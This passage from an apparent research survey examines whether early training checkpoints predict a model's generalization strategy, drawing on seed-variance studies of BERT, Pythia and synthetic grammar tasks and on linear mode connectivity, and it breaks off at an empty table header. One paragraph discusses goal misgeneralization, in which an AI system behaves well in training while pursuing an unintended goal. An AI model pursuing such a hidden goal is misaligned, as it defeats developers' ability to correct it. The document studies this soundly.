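# Predicting from early checkpoints which generalization strategy a training run will adopt

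## The forecasting question and the terms it needs

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match a set of examples. Usually more than one rule fits the examples, so two networks trained on the same examples may agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. A trained model's generalization strategy is the rule or heuristic it follows on inputs where the candidate rules give different answers. Researchers normally identify this strategy by finishing the training and testing the model. In a small body of work, researchers investigate whether they can predict the strategy earlier from measurements of a partly trained model.

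Natural language inference, a standard task for language models, is a well-studied example. The model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must determine whether the premise implies the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by identifying who did what to whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The two methods give different answers if the nouns in the premise are swapped. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge", but it still contains every word of the hypothesis, so a model that relies on overlap will wrongly answer yes.

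This shortcut fits MNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs, closely but not perfectly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can fit them by adding a crude rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule.

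Researchers can design synthetic tasks so that two different rules fit the training data perfectly. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models to turn statements into questions, using only questions for which "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main auxiliary verb" give the same output. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained models to classify strings of parentheses. Their models could classify every training string either by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or by checking that the parentheses nest properly. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which pass the first check but fail the second.

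### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.25 with D = 1 and β = 0.30 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.25 per day, but about 2 percent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and more than half at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the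 forecast depended on the value of D from which they started the search.

They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which a model fits the training data best by using a shortcut. One skin-lesion classifier they cite relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so any model that fitted the data as well as possible had to use it. A developer in that case has nothing to forecast, because one finished run shows what the others will do. Forecasting becomes useful when repeated training gives different results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, for example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one classifier. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test pairs but very differently on pairs where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

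The same ambiguity can affect goals. An AI system that behaves well throughout training may be pursuing the goal its developers intended or a different goal that led to the same behavior there. The two goals lead to different behavior only in new situations, as experiments on "goal misgeneralization" have shown with small agents. Any goal that would explain the system's behavior in training is a goal hypothesis. A developer who could tell early which of these goals a run was heading toward could still change the training.

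### Terms for a training run

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Weight space has one dimension for every weight, so a model is a point in it and a training run traces a path. The loss measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, and each training step moves the weights slightly in a direction that should lower it. Language models are usually trained in two stages, first on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then, starting from the pretrained weights, on a smaller set of examples for a particular task (fine-tuning). The sentence-pair classifiers above are mostly fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from 2018.

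A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, though which choices it fixes varies between experiments. The 100 BERT runs all started from the same pretrained BERT, and the seed set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of the model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the pretraining itself with 278 seeds, so their runs had no weights in common even at the start. Differences between their runs can therefore arise much earlier than in the BERT runs.

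A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one training step. The number of checkpoints available limits how finely researchers can trace a run afterward. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows nine seeds of Pythia-14M, a small public language model, through 154 checkpoints each, for a total of 1,386.

In-distribution (ID) inputs, which make up an ordinary test set, resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from the training data in some way that matters. A diagnostic set is a set of test items, usually OOD, built so that different strategies give different answers. HANS, the diagnostic set that accompanied the judge-and-actor example, targets word overlap and two narrower shortcuts. For each shortcut, its makers wrote five sentence templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples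 from each template. They chose nouns that could plausibly play either role in the sentence, so that a model couldn't use plausibility to guess the answer.

Four models that did well on MNLI mostly scored below 10 percent on the HANS items where the shortcuts fail. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so these models were applying a wrong rule with some consistency. But BERT got 39 percent on one kind of overlap item and 0 percent on another, so "the strategy" of a model trained on natural text is sometimes a summary of uneven behavior. In the synthetic tasks, a model's strategy is closer to a category. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, runs that stabilized ended at either 100 or 0 percent on the diagnostic questions.

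Another way to build such a set is to reverse an association. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), particular tokens tended to fill particular roles during training, and the test prompts swapped those roles. The swap should not affect the performance of a model that had learned the rule. After training in which the association always held, models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed the test, while models with larger vocabularies passed.

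### What counts as a forecast

Let θ_t be the weights after step t, and T the last step. An observer measures something about the run up to step t, such as the position of θ_t in weight space, the model's internal representations of some inputs, or the training curve so far. The observer then forecasts which strategy θ_T will show on the diagnostic set. The observer needs reference runs to make this forecast, which are finished runs of known strategy to compare with the new run. Scoring the forecast requires further runs that were not used to build the method.

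The share of training done when a forecast is made, t/T, is an incomplete measure of how early the forecast is because it depends on the choice of T. Training for longer after the outcome has settled makes the same forecast look earlier. A second reference point helps, such as the step at which ID accuracy levels off or the step at which the final strategy first becomes visible on the diagnostic set.

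*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) uses the first few epochs (passes through the training data) to predict final test accuracy, whether a run will land in the better half of its group, and whether it will break down. It does not predict strategy, so two runs with the same final accuracy and opposite strategies would count as the same outcome. Li and colleagues do predict strategy, using attention patterns (the record of which input symbols a model draws on) from ID strings only, but their main predictions concern finished models, so t equals T. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) grouped fine-tuned models by barrier height and the convexity gap, two related measures of how the loss rises on the straight line between two models. Many runs became more firmly attached to their group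 as fine-tuning went on, and from this they inferred that the final heuristic might be detectable early.

### Two baselines

Any forecast has to beat the base rate, the share of all runs that end with a given strategy. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models and fine-tuned them on a new task, and only 15 (5.4 percent) reached an OOD accuracy of 0.30 or more. A forecaster who predicted poor generalization for every run would be right 94.6 percent of the time but would find none of the 15. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad score for rare outcomes, and it is more useful to count the good runs among those a method selects. Selecting the tenth of runs with the lowest pretraining loss found 2 good runs among 27, while random selection would find between 1 and 2 on average. Accuracy on ID items of the new task was also a poor guide, because runs that never generalized fitted those items as well as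 runs that did.

The base rate should also come from comparable runs. In the parentheses experiments, models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers sometimes did. A method tested on a mixture of all three depths could score well by detecting the number of layers, which the experimenter knew before training. Li and colleagues checked for this and found that attention patterns improved predictions beyond what such settings alone could achieve.

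The other baseline is a direct behavioral test of the same early checkpoint. The observer runs θ_t on the diagnostic set and predicts that the model will keep behaving as it does now. This takes little compute and requires no theory about weight space. If a more elaborate measurement is right no more often than this baseline, it adds nothing to the forecast, though it may be interesting for other reasons.

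An early behavioral test can be wrong in several ways. Some one-layer models in the parentheses task ended with the counting rule but passed through a phase in which their OOD accuracy matched that of a cruder rule based only on the first symbol, so a test during that phase would have given the wrong forecast. In the question-formation task, Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and found seeds whose OOD accuracy fluctuated during training while ID accuracy stayed steady. For those runs, the result of an early test depends heavily on the step chosen, and the "final" strategy also depends to some extent on which step is treated as final.

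Larger models show some of the same problems. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of language models on sentence-pair inference and tracked their scores on seven other test sets throughout. Scores oscillated for the 30-billion-parameter OPT model but not for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2. The researchers then removed the part of each OOD score that ID accuracy could explain. The remaining scores on two test sets could rise and fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. A good early result on one diagnostic set is therefore weak evidence about results on another.

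A behavioral test also requires that someone has thought of the rival strategies and can write items that separate them. A measurement that uses only ID inputs avoids this requirement only partly, because the labels for its reference runs come from a diagnostic set. Without that set, an observer can tell which group of reference runs a new run resembles more, but not what either group will do.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

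The claim that finished runs differ needs the least evidence: several runs and a diagnostic set. It says nothing about when the difference arose.

The claim that the difference becomes fixed early means that there is a decision point well before the end of training, a step after which small disturbances no longer change which strategy a run ends with. Establishing this requires an intervention. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, added a little noise to one copy, and trained both to the end on identical data in identical order. Near the start, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different basins, but the same change made later was not. A basin is a region of weight space in which loss does not rise along a straight line between models. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural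 Networks* (2025) describes a similar inflection point. These experiments show when a run's basin becomes fixed, but models in different basins could still have the same strategy. Some runs, such as the oscillating seeds, have no decision point.

A forecast depends on an observer being able to read the difference between runs early, which does not follow from the outcome being fixed early. Suppose that 200 runs of the sentence-pair classifier last 30,000 steps each, and that half end with word overlap and half with sentence structure. At step 1,000 an experimenter makes 20 copies of every run, gives each copy its own data order from there on, and finds that all 20 copies of any one run end with the same strategy. The outcome has clearly settled by step 1,000. But suppose that it depends on whether two particular units inside the network have the same sign, and that the relevant pair is different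 in every run. The loss curves of the two kinds of run coincide, new runs lie equally far from both kinds of reference run, and until step 20,000 every checkpoint answers the diagnostic set at random. A forecast from these measurements at step 1,000 will be right half the time, which is the base rate. The experimenter had to train 4,000 copies to the end to discover that the outcome had already settled.

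It can also be possible to forecast a run's final strategy before that strategy is fixed. If a feature visible at step 500 raises the chance that the run will end up relying on sentence structure from 50 to 70 percent, a forecast at that step beats the base rate, even though the remaining data could still change any single run's outcome.

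## Runs that differ only in their random seed

Repeating a training procedure with different seeds shows which strategies it can produce and how often each occurs. These frequencies are the base rates for a forecast. Testing earlier checkpoints as well shows how long a run's behavior keeps changing, and therefore how informative a single early test is.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The early evidence came from small networks and artificial tasks. In a 2018 experiment, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a few generalized well. McCoy and colleagues later asked whether a pretrained language model would vary as much after learning from natural text that nobody had designed to be ambiguous. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, with three passes through the data each time.

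The seed determined only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier on top of BERT. Because the two varied together, the experiment cannot show which had more effect. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, which make up nearly the whole model, but fine-tuning then adjusted those too.

Besides word overlap, HANS targets two narrower shortcuts. The subsequence heuristic accepts a hypothesis only if it is an unbroken stretch of the premise. Given "The doctor near the actor danced", it wrongly accepts "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic accepts only stretches that form a complete grammatical unit, such as the clause "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

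All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary MNLI pairs. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 models got 6,526 right, and all 100 got another 526 wrong.

On the HANS items where word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The correct answer to these items is always that the premise does not imply the hypothesis. The items come in five sentence types, and the table gives the 100 models' percentage accuracy on each.

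| Sentence type | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 |
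| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Test noise explains little of this spread, because with 1,000 items of each type, the sampling error of any one score is at most about 1.6 percentage points. A general bias against answering yes does not explain it either. That bias would also have lowered scores on the items where overlap gives the right answer, but all 100 models scored between 93 and 98 percent on those items.

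Although the runs varied widely overall, almost every model got almost every passive sentence wrong, so a forecaster could predict that failure without looking at a run. Failure was also largely predictable for the two narrower shortcuts. Accuracy ranged only from 1 to 14 percent on items where the subsequence heuristic fails, and from 3 to 24 percent on items where the constituent heuristic fails. The exception was a group of constituent items such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not imply that the senators ran. The models scored between 14 and 70 percent on these.

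Even the best of the 100 models scored only 55 percent on the overlap items overall, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so none had reliably learned to use sentence structure. Judged by accuracy alone, the runs differ in how strongly they rely on overlap, and a forecaster would have to predict each run's accuracy or choose a cutoff to separate the strategies. Juneja and colleagues later found separate basins among these same models, which suggests a sharper division than the accuracies do.

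McCoy and colleagues suggested that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, so small random differences decide which one a run reaches. If so, the spread should be smaller for models with stronger built-in biases toward some rules over others, or when the training data covers more kinds of sentences. They also expected the spread to be even wider if each run repeated pretraining as well as fine-tuning.

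### Two rules that fit the data exactly

Qin and colleagues used two synthetic tasks with a vocabulary of 72 words. In each task, two rules fit the training data perfectly. In one task, question formation, the hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front of the sentence, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

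In tense inflection, the model changes a past-tense sentence to the present. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule gives "smiles", which agrees with the subject, "zebra", while the linear rule gives "smile", which agrees with the nearest noun, "peacocks". Both rules give the same verb for every training sentence, because the subject and the nearest noun are always both singular or both plural.

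Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps, using six layers for question formation and four for tense inflection. In their main experiments, they used the same 50 seeds for each version of the training data, and the seed set both the initial weights and the order of the examples. Every model reached 100 percent accuracy on in-distribution test items. On the out-of-distribution questions, a model that always applies the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent and one that always applies the linear rule scores 0.

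To measure how much a run's behavior changed during training, they tested it on the OOD items every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation (TV), the average size of the change between neighboring checkpoints:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Acc_t is the OOD accuracy at checkpoint t, the sum runs over the checkpoints in T, and |T| is the number of those checkpoints. Suppose a run starts at 0 and its next four readings are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The changes are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so TV is 1/4 = 0.25. A second run also starts at 0, but its next four readings are 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. Its changes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, so TV is 2.6/4 = 0.65. Both runs end with the hierarchical rule, but the second run's accuracy fluctuated much more during training.

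TV does not show when a run changed, which a forecaster needs to know. A full run has 150 intervals between checkpoints, so a single rise from 0 to 1 gives a TV below 0.01 whether it happens at step 20,000 or step 280,000. A run that swung widely at first and then settled can have the same TV as one that began to swing near the end. TV for a whole run also cannot be calculated until the run ends, so it is not enough by itself to forecast the run's outcome.

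In question formation, Qin and colleagues found that runs with low TV ended at either 0 or 100 percent, while runs with higher TV tended to end somewhere in between. Part of this pattern follows from the measurement, since a run that is still swinging at the last step will often stop between the extremes. But a run could also have held steady at 50 percent, and the stable runs did not. With some mixtures of training data, some stable runs ended at 0 percent and others at 100, so runs with the same data and equally good ID accuracy applied opposite rules.

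### How the training data set the odds

The proportion of runs that ended with each rule depended heavily on center-embedded sentences, in which a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". In a right-branching sentence, extra material comes after the main clause, so the words that depend on each other stay close together. The training questions could not include center-embedded sentences because these would have revealed the correct rule. The training data therefore also included a second task, in which the model copied statements that could take any form.

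Qin and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed only the statements. When they used no statements, or only right-branching ones, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored that rule. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model must learn to predict each next word of the statements. In right-branching sentences, it can often predict the next word from the previous one or two, but in center-embedded sentences it has to keep track of a subject across an intervening clause. A model that has learned to do this for statements then tends to use the same structure for questions.

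Small changes to the mixture had large effects. Each version of the data had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements. Changing 1 percent of the statements from center-embedded to right-branching considerably lowered the typical OOD accuracy. Models trained with 99 percent right-branching statements consistently learned the linear rule. But when the remaining 500 or so center-embedded statements were also replaced, OOD accuracy rose to about 25 percent, roughly the level of random guessing on this test, which means that the models had learned neither rule.

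In tense inflection, the same model could do well on one kind of sentence and badly on another. When only 5 percent of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching out-of-distribution sentences and near chance on center-embedded ones. As that share rose to 50 percent, most seeds began to succeed on both. Anyone making a forecast for this task therefore has to specify which kind of sentence it covers.

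The variety of sentence structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues measured it by counting the distinct syntax trees among the statements, where two sentences share a tree if they differ only in their words. With center-embedded statements built from fewer than five trees, runs were stable but learned no general rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen or very similar ones, and guessed on the rest. With 5 to 20 trees, OOD accuracy swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. The same progression appeared when 99 percent of the statements were right-branching, except that the runs with the most varied data settled on the linear rule. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't prove that a model follows a general rule, because a model that has memorized a few structures can also produce one.

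In these results, the seed matters most when parts of the data favor different rules or when the data contain an intermediate number of structures, so those are the conditions in which forecasting an individual run is worthwhile. However, many runs under those conditions never settle on a rule.

### What one early reading can miss

On the original question-formation data, early behavior is misleading because all runs pass through the same phase. Qin and colleagues report that every run fell to 0 percent on the OOD questions after the training loss leveled off, and that some runs began to use the hierarchical rule only later. An observer who tested the models during the shared phase would have predicted the linear rule for every seed. Repeating the test at the next few checkpoints would have given the same result and made the prediction look more secure.

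After that phase the runs diverged, and many swung widely between high and low OOD accuracy. For some seeds the swings continued to the end of training, even though the step size steadily decreased. To interpret a single score of 80 percent from such a run, an observer would need to know how often earlier runs with a similar score at that point in training ended with each rule. Several consecutive scores would help distinguish a settled run from a swinging one, but only after the phase that all runs pass through.

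Large language models show similar swings during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a blog post from May 2026, Wen, Wu and colleagues tested successive publicly released checkpoints of four models, OLMo3 7B and 32B and Apertus 8B and 70B. In these tests the ambiguous examples are in the prompt. One prompt shows the solved problems 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then asks for 68 − 60. The answers 1, 2 and 3 fit both correct arithmetic and counting upward, so a model answers 8 if it subtracts and 4 if it continues the count.

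On this test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues found similar reversals on other tests. In one, the prompt swaps the labels on positive and negative film reviews, and the model has to follow the swapped labels. In another, it has to judge facts that sound false. Larger models switched less on the easier tests but still switched on harder ones.

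Wen and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the swings. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets changed smoothly over the same training, so the models were not getting better and worse at everything. The researchers also looked at the probabilities the models gave each answer, because a tiny change in probability can flip the preferred answer and make a small shift look large. Taking one extra training step from a checkpoint barely changed the model's answers, even with a very large step size. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

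The single-step test shows that a small change does not easily flip a checkpoint's behavior. It is weaker evidence about gradual change, because about 20 billion tokens of training separate the score of 81 percent from the score of 0. Wen and colleagues propose that general and shallow mechanisms compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which ones prevail. In a small experiment on this idea, they continued training an OLMo3 checkpoint on selected data. Depending on the selection, the model stayed with arithmetic or with counting, while on randomly chosen data it kept switching. They tried this on only one of their tests and call the experiment preliminary.

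A checkpoint that generalized well on one dataset often did badly on another. When the prompt reversed the labels, scores on two collections of film reviews correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints. Between film reviews and texts sorted by topic, the correlation was below 0.1. Scores were closely correlated when the items were paraphrases of one another.

Measurements of the model's internals were not an easy replacement. Wen and colleagues tried five measures, based on activations or gradients, that are meant to indicate how complex a model's solution is. For each measure they picked the layer that correlated best with generalization, and the average correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.54. But random numbers treated the same way reached 0.4, because choosing the best of many layers inflates the correlation. Wen and colleagues also compared each measure with the model's behavior at the same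 checkpoint, which should be easier to match than its behavior later.

Each model comes from a single pretraining run, so the design does not separate the effects of different seeds. Another run with the same data might switch at other points or hardly at all. The main results also leave out the training stages after general pretraining, so they do not show how long the switching lasts. Still, the swing from 81 percent to 0 and back shows that consecutive large checkpoints can give very different test results.

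### How general the spread is

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated BERT's pretraining, which the 100 fine-tuning runs had shared. They trained 25 models for two million steps each, with different initial weights and data orders. They also saved 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, so that others could study how differences develop.

The researchers illustrated the spread with coreference, the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. They trained a small classifier on top of each pretrained model and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Overall accuracy was nearly constant across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2 percent, but the correlation between a model's preference for male or female pronouns and the actual proportions of men and women in those occupations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A model near 0.7 treated the occupation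 as a strong clue to gender, while a model near 0.1 hardly used it.

Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers for each pretrained model and concluded that much of the spread came from pretraining. Continuing the pretraining for another 50,000 steps on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, but the correlations for individual seeds still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. As in the grammar tasks, changing the data shifted the runs as a group but did not eliminate the differences between them. The experiment does not directly test the prediction that repeating the pretraining would widen the spread on HANS, because it used a different task and measure.

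*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of repeated runs for models that generate text, and its runs look much more uniform at first. It contains ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the way documents were combined into training sequences. On standard multiple-choice tests, runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy throughout training. Only two of the 50 runs did unusually poorly, and both were 410-million-parameter runs with sudden spikes in training loss.

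Models with similar accuracy again gave different answers. van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement between seeds was about 0.7 near step 1,000, perhaps because all the models were then choosing the same wrong answers. It was lower, around 0.5, from about step 10,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Early agreement between runs therefore doesn't indicate that they will end up alike.

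The stability reported in *PolyPythias* is consistent with the spread on HANS, because most of its tests measure ordinary task performance, and the 100 BERT models were also nearly identical on that kind of test. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large differences between seeds in their measures of gender bias, but they suspected that small or badly written tests caused them. The same doubt applies in part to the coreference result, which rests on only 60 occupations. A wide range of scores shows that runs follow different strategies only if the diagnostic set is large and reliable enough to measure each run well.

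Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed can also score similarly but give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the average accuracy was 68.4 percent, and two runs disagreed on about 21 percent of the items. The paper also reports that two runs were both right on only 52 percent of the items in a paraphrase recognition task, but this does not fit its other results. If models average 90 percent accuracy, two of them must both be right on at least 80 percent of the items on average. All of these tests were in-distribution, so the disagreements do not show which rules the runs would follow on unfamiliar inputs.

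Large models are harder to study across seeds because each seed requires another pretraining run. One of the 25 BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 specialized chips, and *PolyPythias* stops at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Madaan and colleagues that trained ten copies of the much larger Llama-2-7B with different seeds. Its checkpoints were not public, so other researchers could not test those runs for competing strategies. Yang and Park's 278 pretraining runs, which rarely succeeded on a new task, cover far more seeds.

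The spread across seeds also depends on a model's design. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained small recurrent models, which carry information forward from one input to the next, to keep a running total of a sequence of digits and give the remainder after division by 5. The training sequences had at most 40 digits. On sequences of 80, the basic design averaged 69.2 percent accuracy over seven seeds, with a standard deviation of 22.4 percentage points. When the researchers gave the top layer access to earlier updates to the model's memory, the average barely changed, at 70.8 percent, but the standard deviation fell to 8.3 points.

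Another design, which gave the top layer access to more of the model's internal state, did slightly better, with an average of 74.8 percent and a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Standard deviations from seven seeds are only rough estimates, but the result fits the suggestion by McCoy and colleagues that a model's built-in preferences affect how much its runs differ. A base rate measured for one design may therefore be wrong for another, even if both have the same average accuracy.

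### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

A run that does unusually well on one test may owe part of its score to the particular items in that test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) examined this possibility for image classifiers. It measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that the model's answer will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, ε.

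Le and Cao trained ten models with different seeds on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and stopped each run once its accuracy reached 99.4 percent. The final accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the models' certified robustness at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They also trained ten models to recognize frost in images of the surface of Mars. Those models' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.198 points, and their certified robustness varied by up to 11.8 points, depending on ε.

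To test whether seeds that did well on some images also did well on others, they split the 100 test images for each task into two halves and compared the models' scores on them. For MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6 percent at every ε they tried. For the Mars images, it ranged from 31.1 to 83.4 percent. Picking the Mars model that scored best on one half would therefore have been a poor way to find the best model for the other, even though both halves came from the same test collection.

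The small number of images probably accounts for some of this difference. When the Mars correlation was lowest, the models' average certified robustness was 62.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points between seeds. A score near 62 percent on 50 images can have a sampling error of up to about 7 points, which is enough to change the ranking of models that close together. The MNIST models differed by much more, so the same amount of noise could leave their ranking intact. With only ten models, an observed correlation of 31 percent is also compatible with true values from about −40 to 80 percent. The lucky Mars seeds were hard to identify in this experiment, but their advantages may still have been real.

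For ordinary accuracy, such advantages may depend almost entirely on which test items are used. Le and Cao cite a 2023 study by Jordan in which the correlation between seeds' scores on two test sets was only 3.1 percent. Seeds that did better on the first set did no better on average on the second. Similarly, if a forecaster labels reference runs with a small diagnostic set and the strategies differ only slightly in their scores, some labels will reflect luck with the test items, which even a perfect measurement of the early run could not predict.

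## Linear paths between finished runs

Researchers can compare finished runs by their weights as well as by their answers on diagnostic sets. Two models with the same architecture are points in weight space, and every point on the straight line between them is also a model, whose loss researchers can measure. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the two models lie in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues asked whether models in the same basin also follow the same generalization strategy. If they do, a run's position in weight space might identify its strategy before a diagnostic test could.

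### Barrier height and the convexity gap

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two trained models. Linear interpolation mixes them in a proportion α:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 1 the mixture is model A, at α = 0 it is model B, and at α = 0.5 each weight is the average of the two models' weights. The barrier height is the largest excess of the loss L on this line over the straight-line average of the two end losses:

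BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ_α) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B))]

Two models have linear mode connectivity when this height is close to zero. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. An earlier version, from Frankle and colleagues (2020), subtracts the unweighted mean of the two end losses at every point. Papers still use both versions, which give different results when one model has a higher loss than the other. If the loss climbs steadily from 0.20 to 0.40, the newer formula gives a barrier height of 0 and the older one gives 0.10, although no ridge separates the models.

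Juneja and colleagues needed a measure that would also register a ridge between two dips. Their convexity gap is the largest barrier height on any sub-segment of the line:

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over γ and β of BH(θ_γ, θ_β)

Suppose the losses at five equally spaced points on the path are 0.40, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.40. Both ends have the same loss, so the straight-line average is 0.40 everywhere. The loss exceeds that average only at the midpoint, by 0.05, so the barrier height is 0.05. On the shorter segment from the second point to the fourth, both ends have a loss of 0.30 and the midpoint has 0.45, so the barrier height is 0.15. No other sub-segment has a higher barrier, so the convexity gap is also 0.15. If a run had settled at the second point, its loss would have to rise by 0.15 before it could reach the fourth in a straight line.

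For a group of models to be a basin in the strict sense, Juneja and colleagues require a low gap between every pair and also a low loss, up to a tolerance ε, for averages of three or more models. When they mapped the loss on planes through three models, they found a raised area in the middle even when all three came from the same group, though it was smaller than when the groups were mixed.

### Clusters in three tasks

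Juneja and colleagues interpolated between BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. From the 100 models, which all started from the same pretrained weights, they took the five that scored highest on the lexical overlap items of HANS and the five that scored lowest. The high scorers were well connected to one another, and so were the low scorers, but the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs rose on the lines between a high scorer and a low scorer. Earlier work on image classifiers gave little reason to expect separate basins, since Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang had found in 2020 that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected.

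They then compared all 4,950 pairs of the 100 models. For each pair, they drew 512 random MNLI validation examples and measured the loss on them at intervals of one tenth along the line. They calculated each pair's convexity gap and applied spectral clustering, an algorithm that uses pairwise distances to place items in a low-dimensional space and then groups them by position. They did not give the algorithm any HANS results. It found one cluster of 88 models and one of 12. The cluster assignments were the same when they used only 256 examples per path.

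The researchers applied the same plan to two more tasks. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a model classifies pairs of questions as duplicates or non-duplicates. Its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with rearranged words, so two questions can share all their words and still differ in meaning. The researchers fine-tuned 100 BERT models on QQP and another 48 on CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences from linguistics papers, such as "Betsy buttered the toast" and "Betsy buttered at the toast". The OOD sentences in CoLA come from a different set of papers.

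The table gives each cluster's average score and the gap between the averages, in standard deviations of the larger cluster. F1 combines the share of true duplicates that a model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right. The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

| Task | Test items | Score | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
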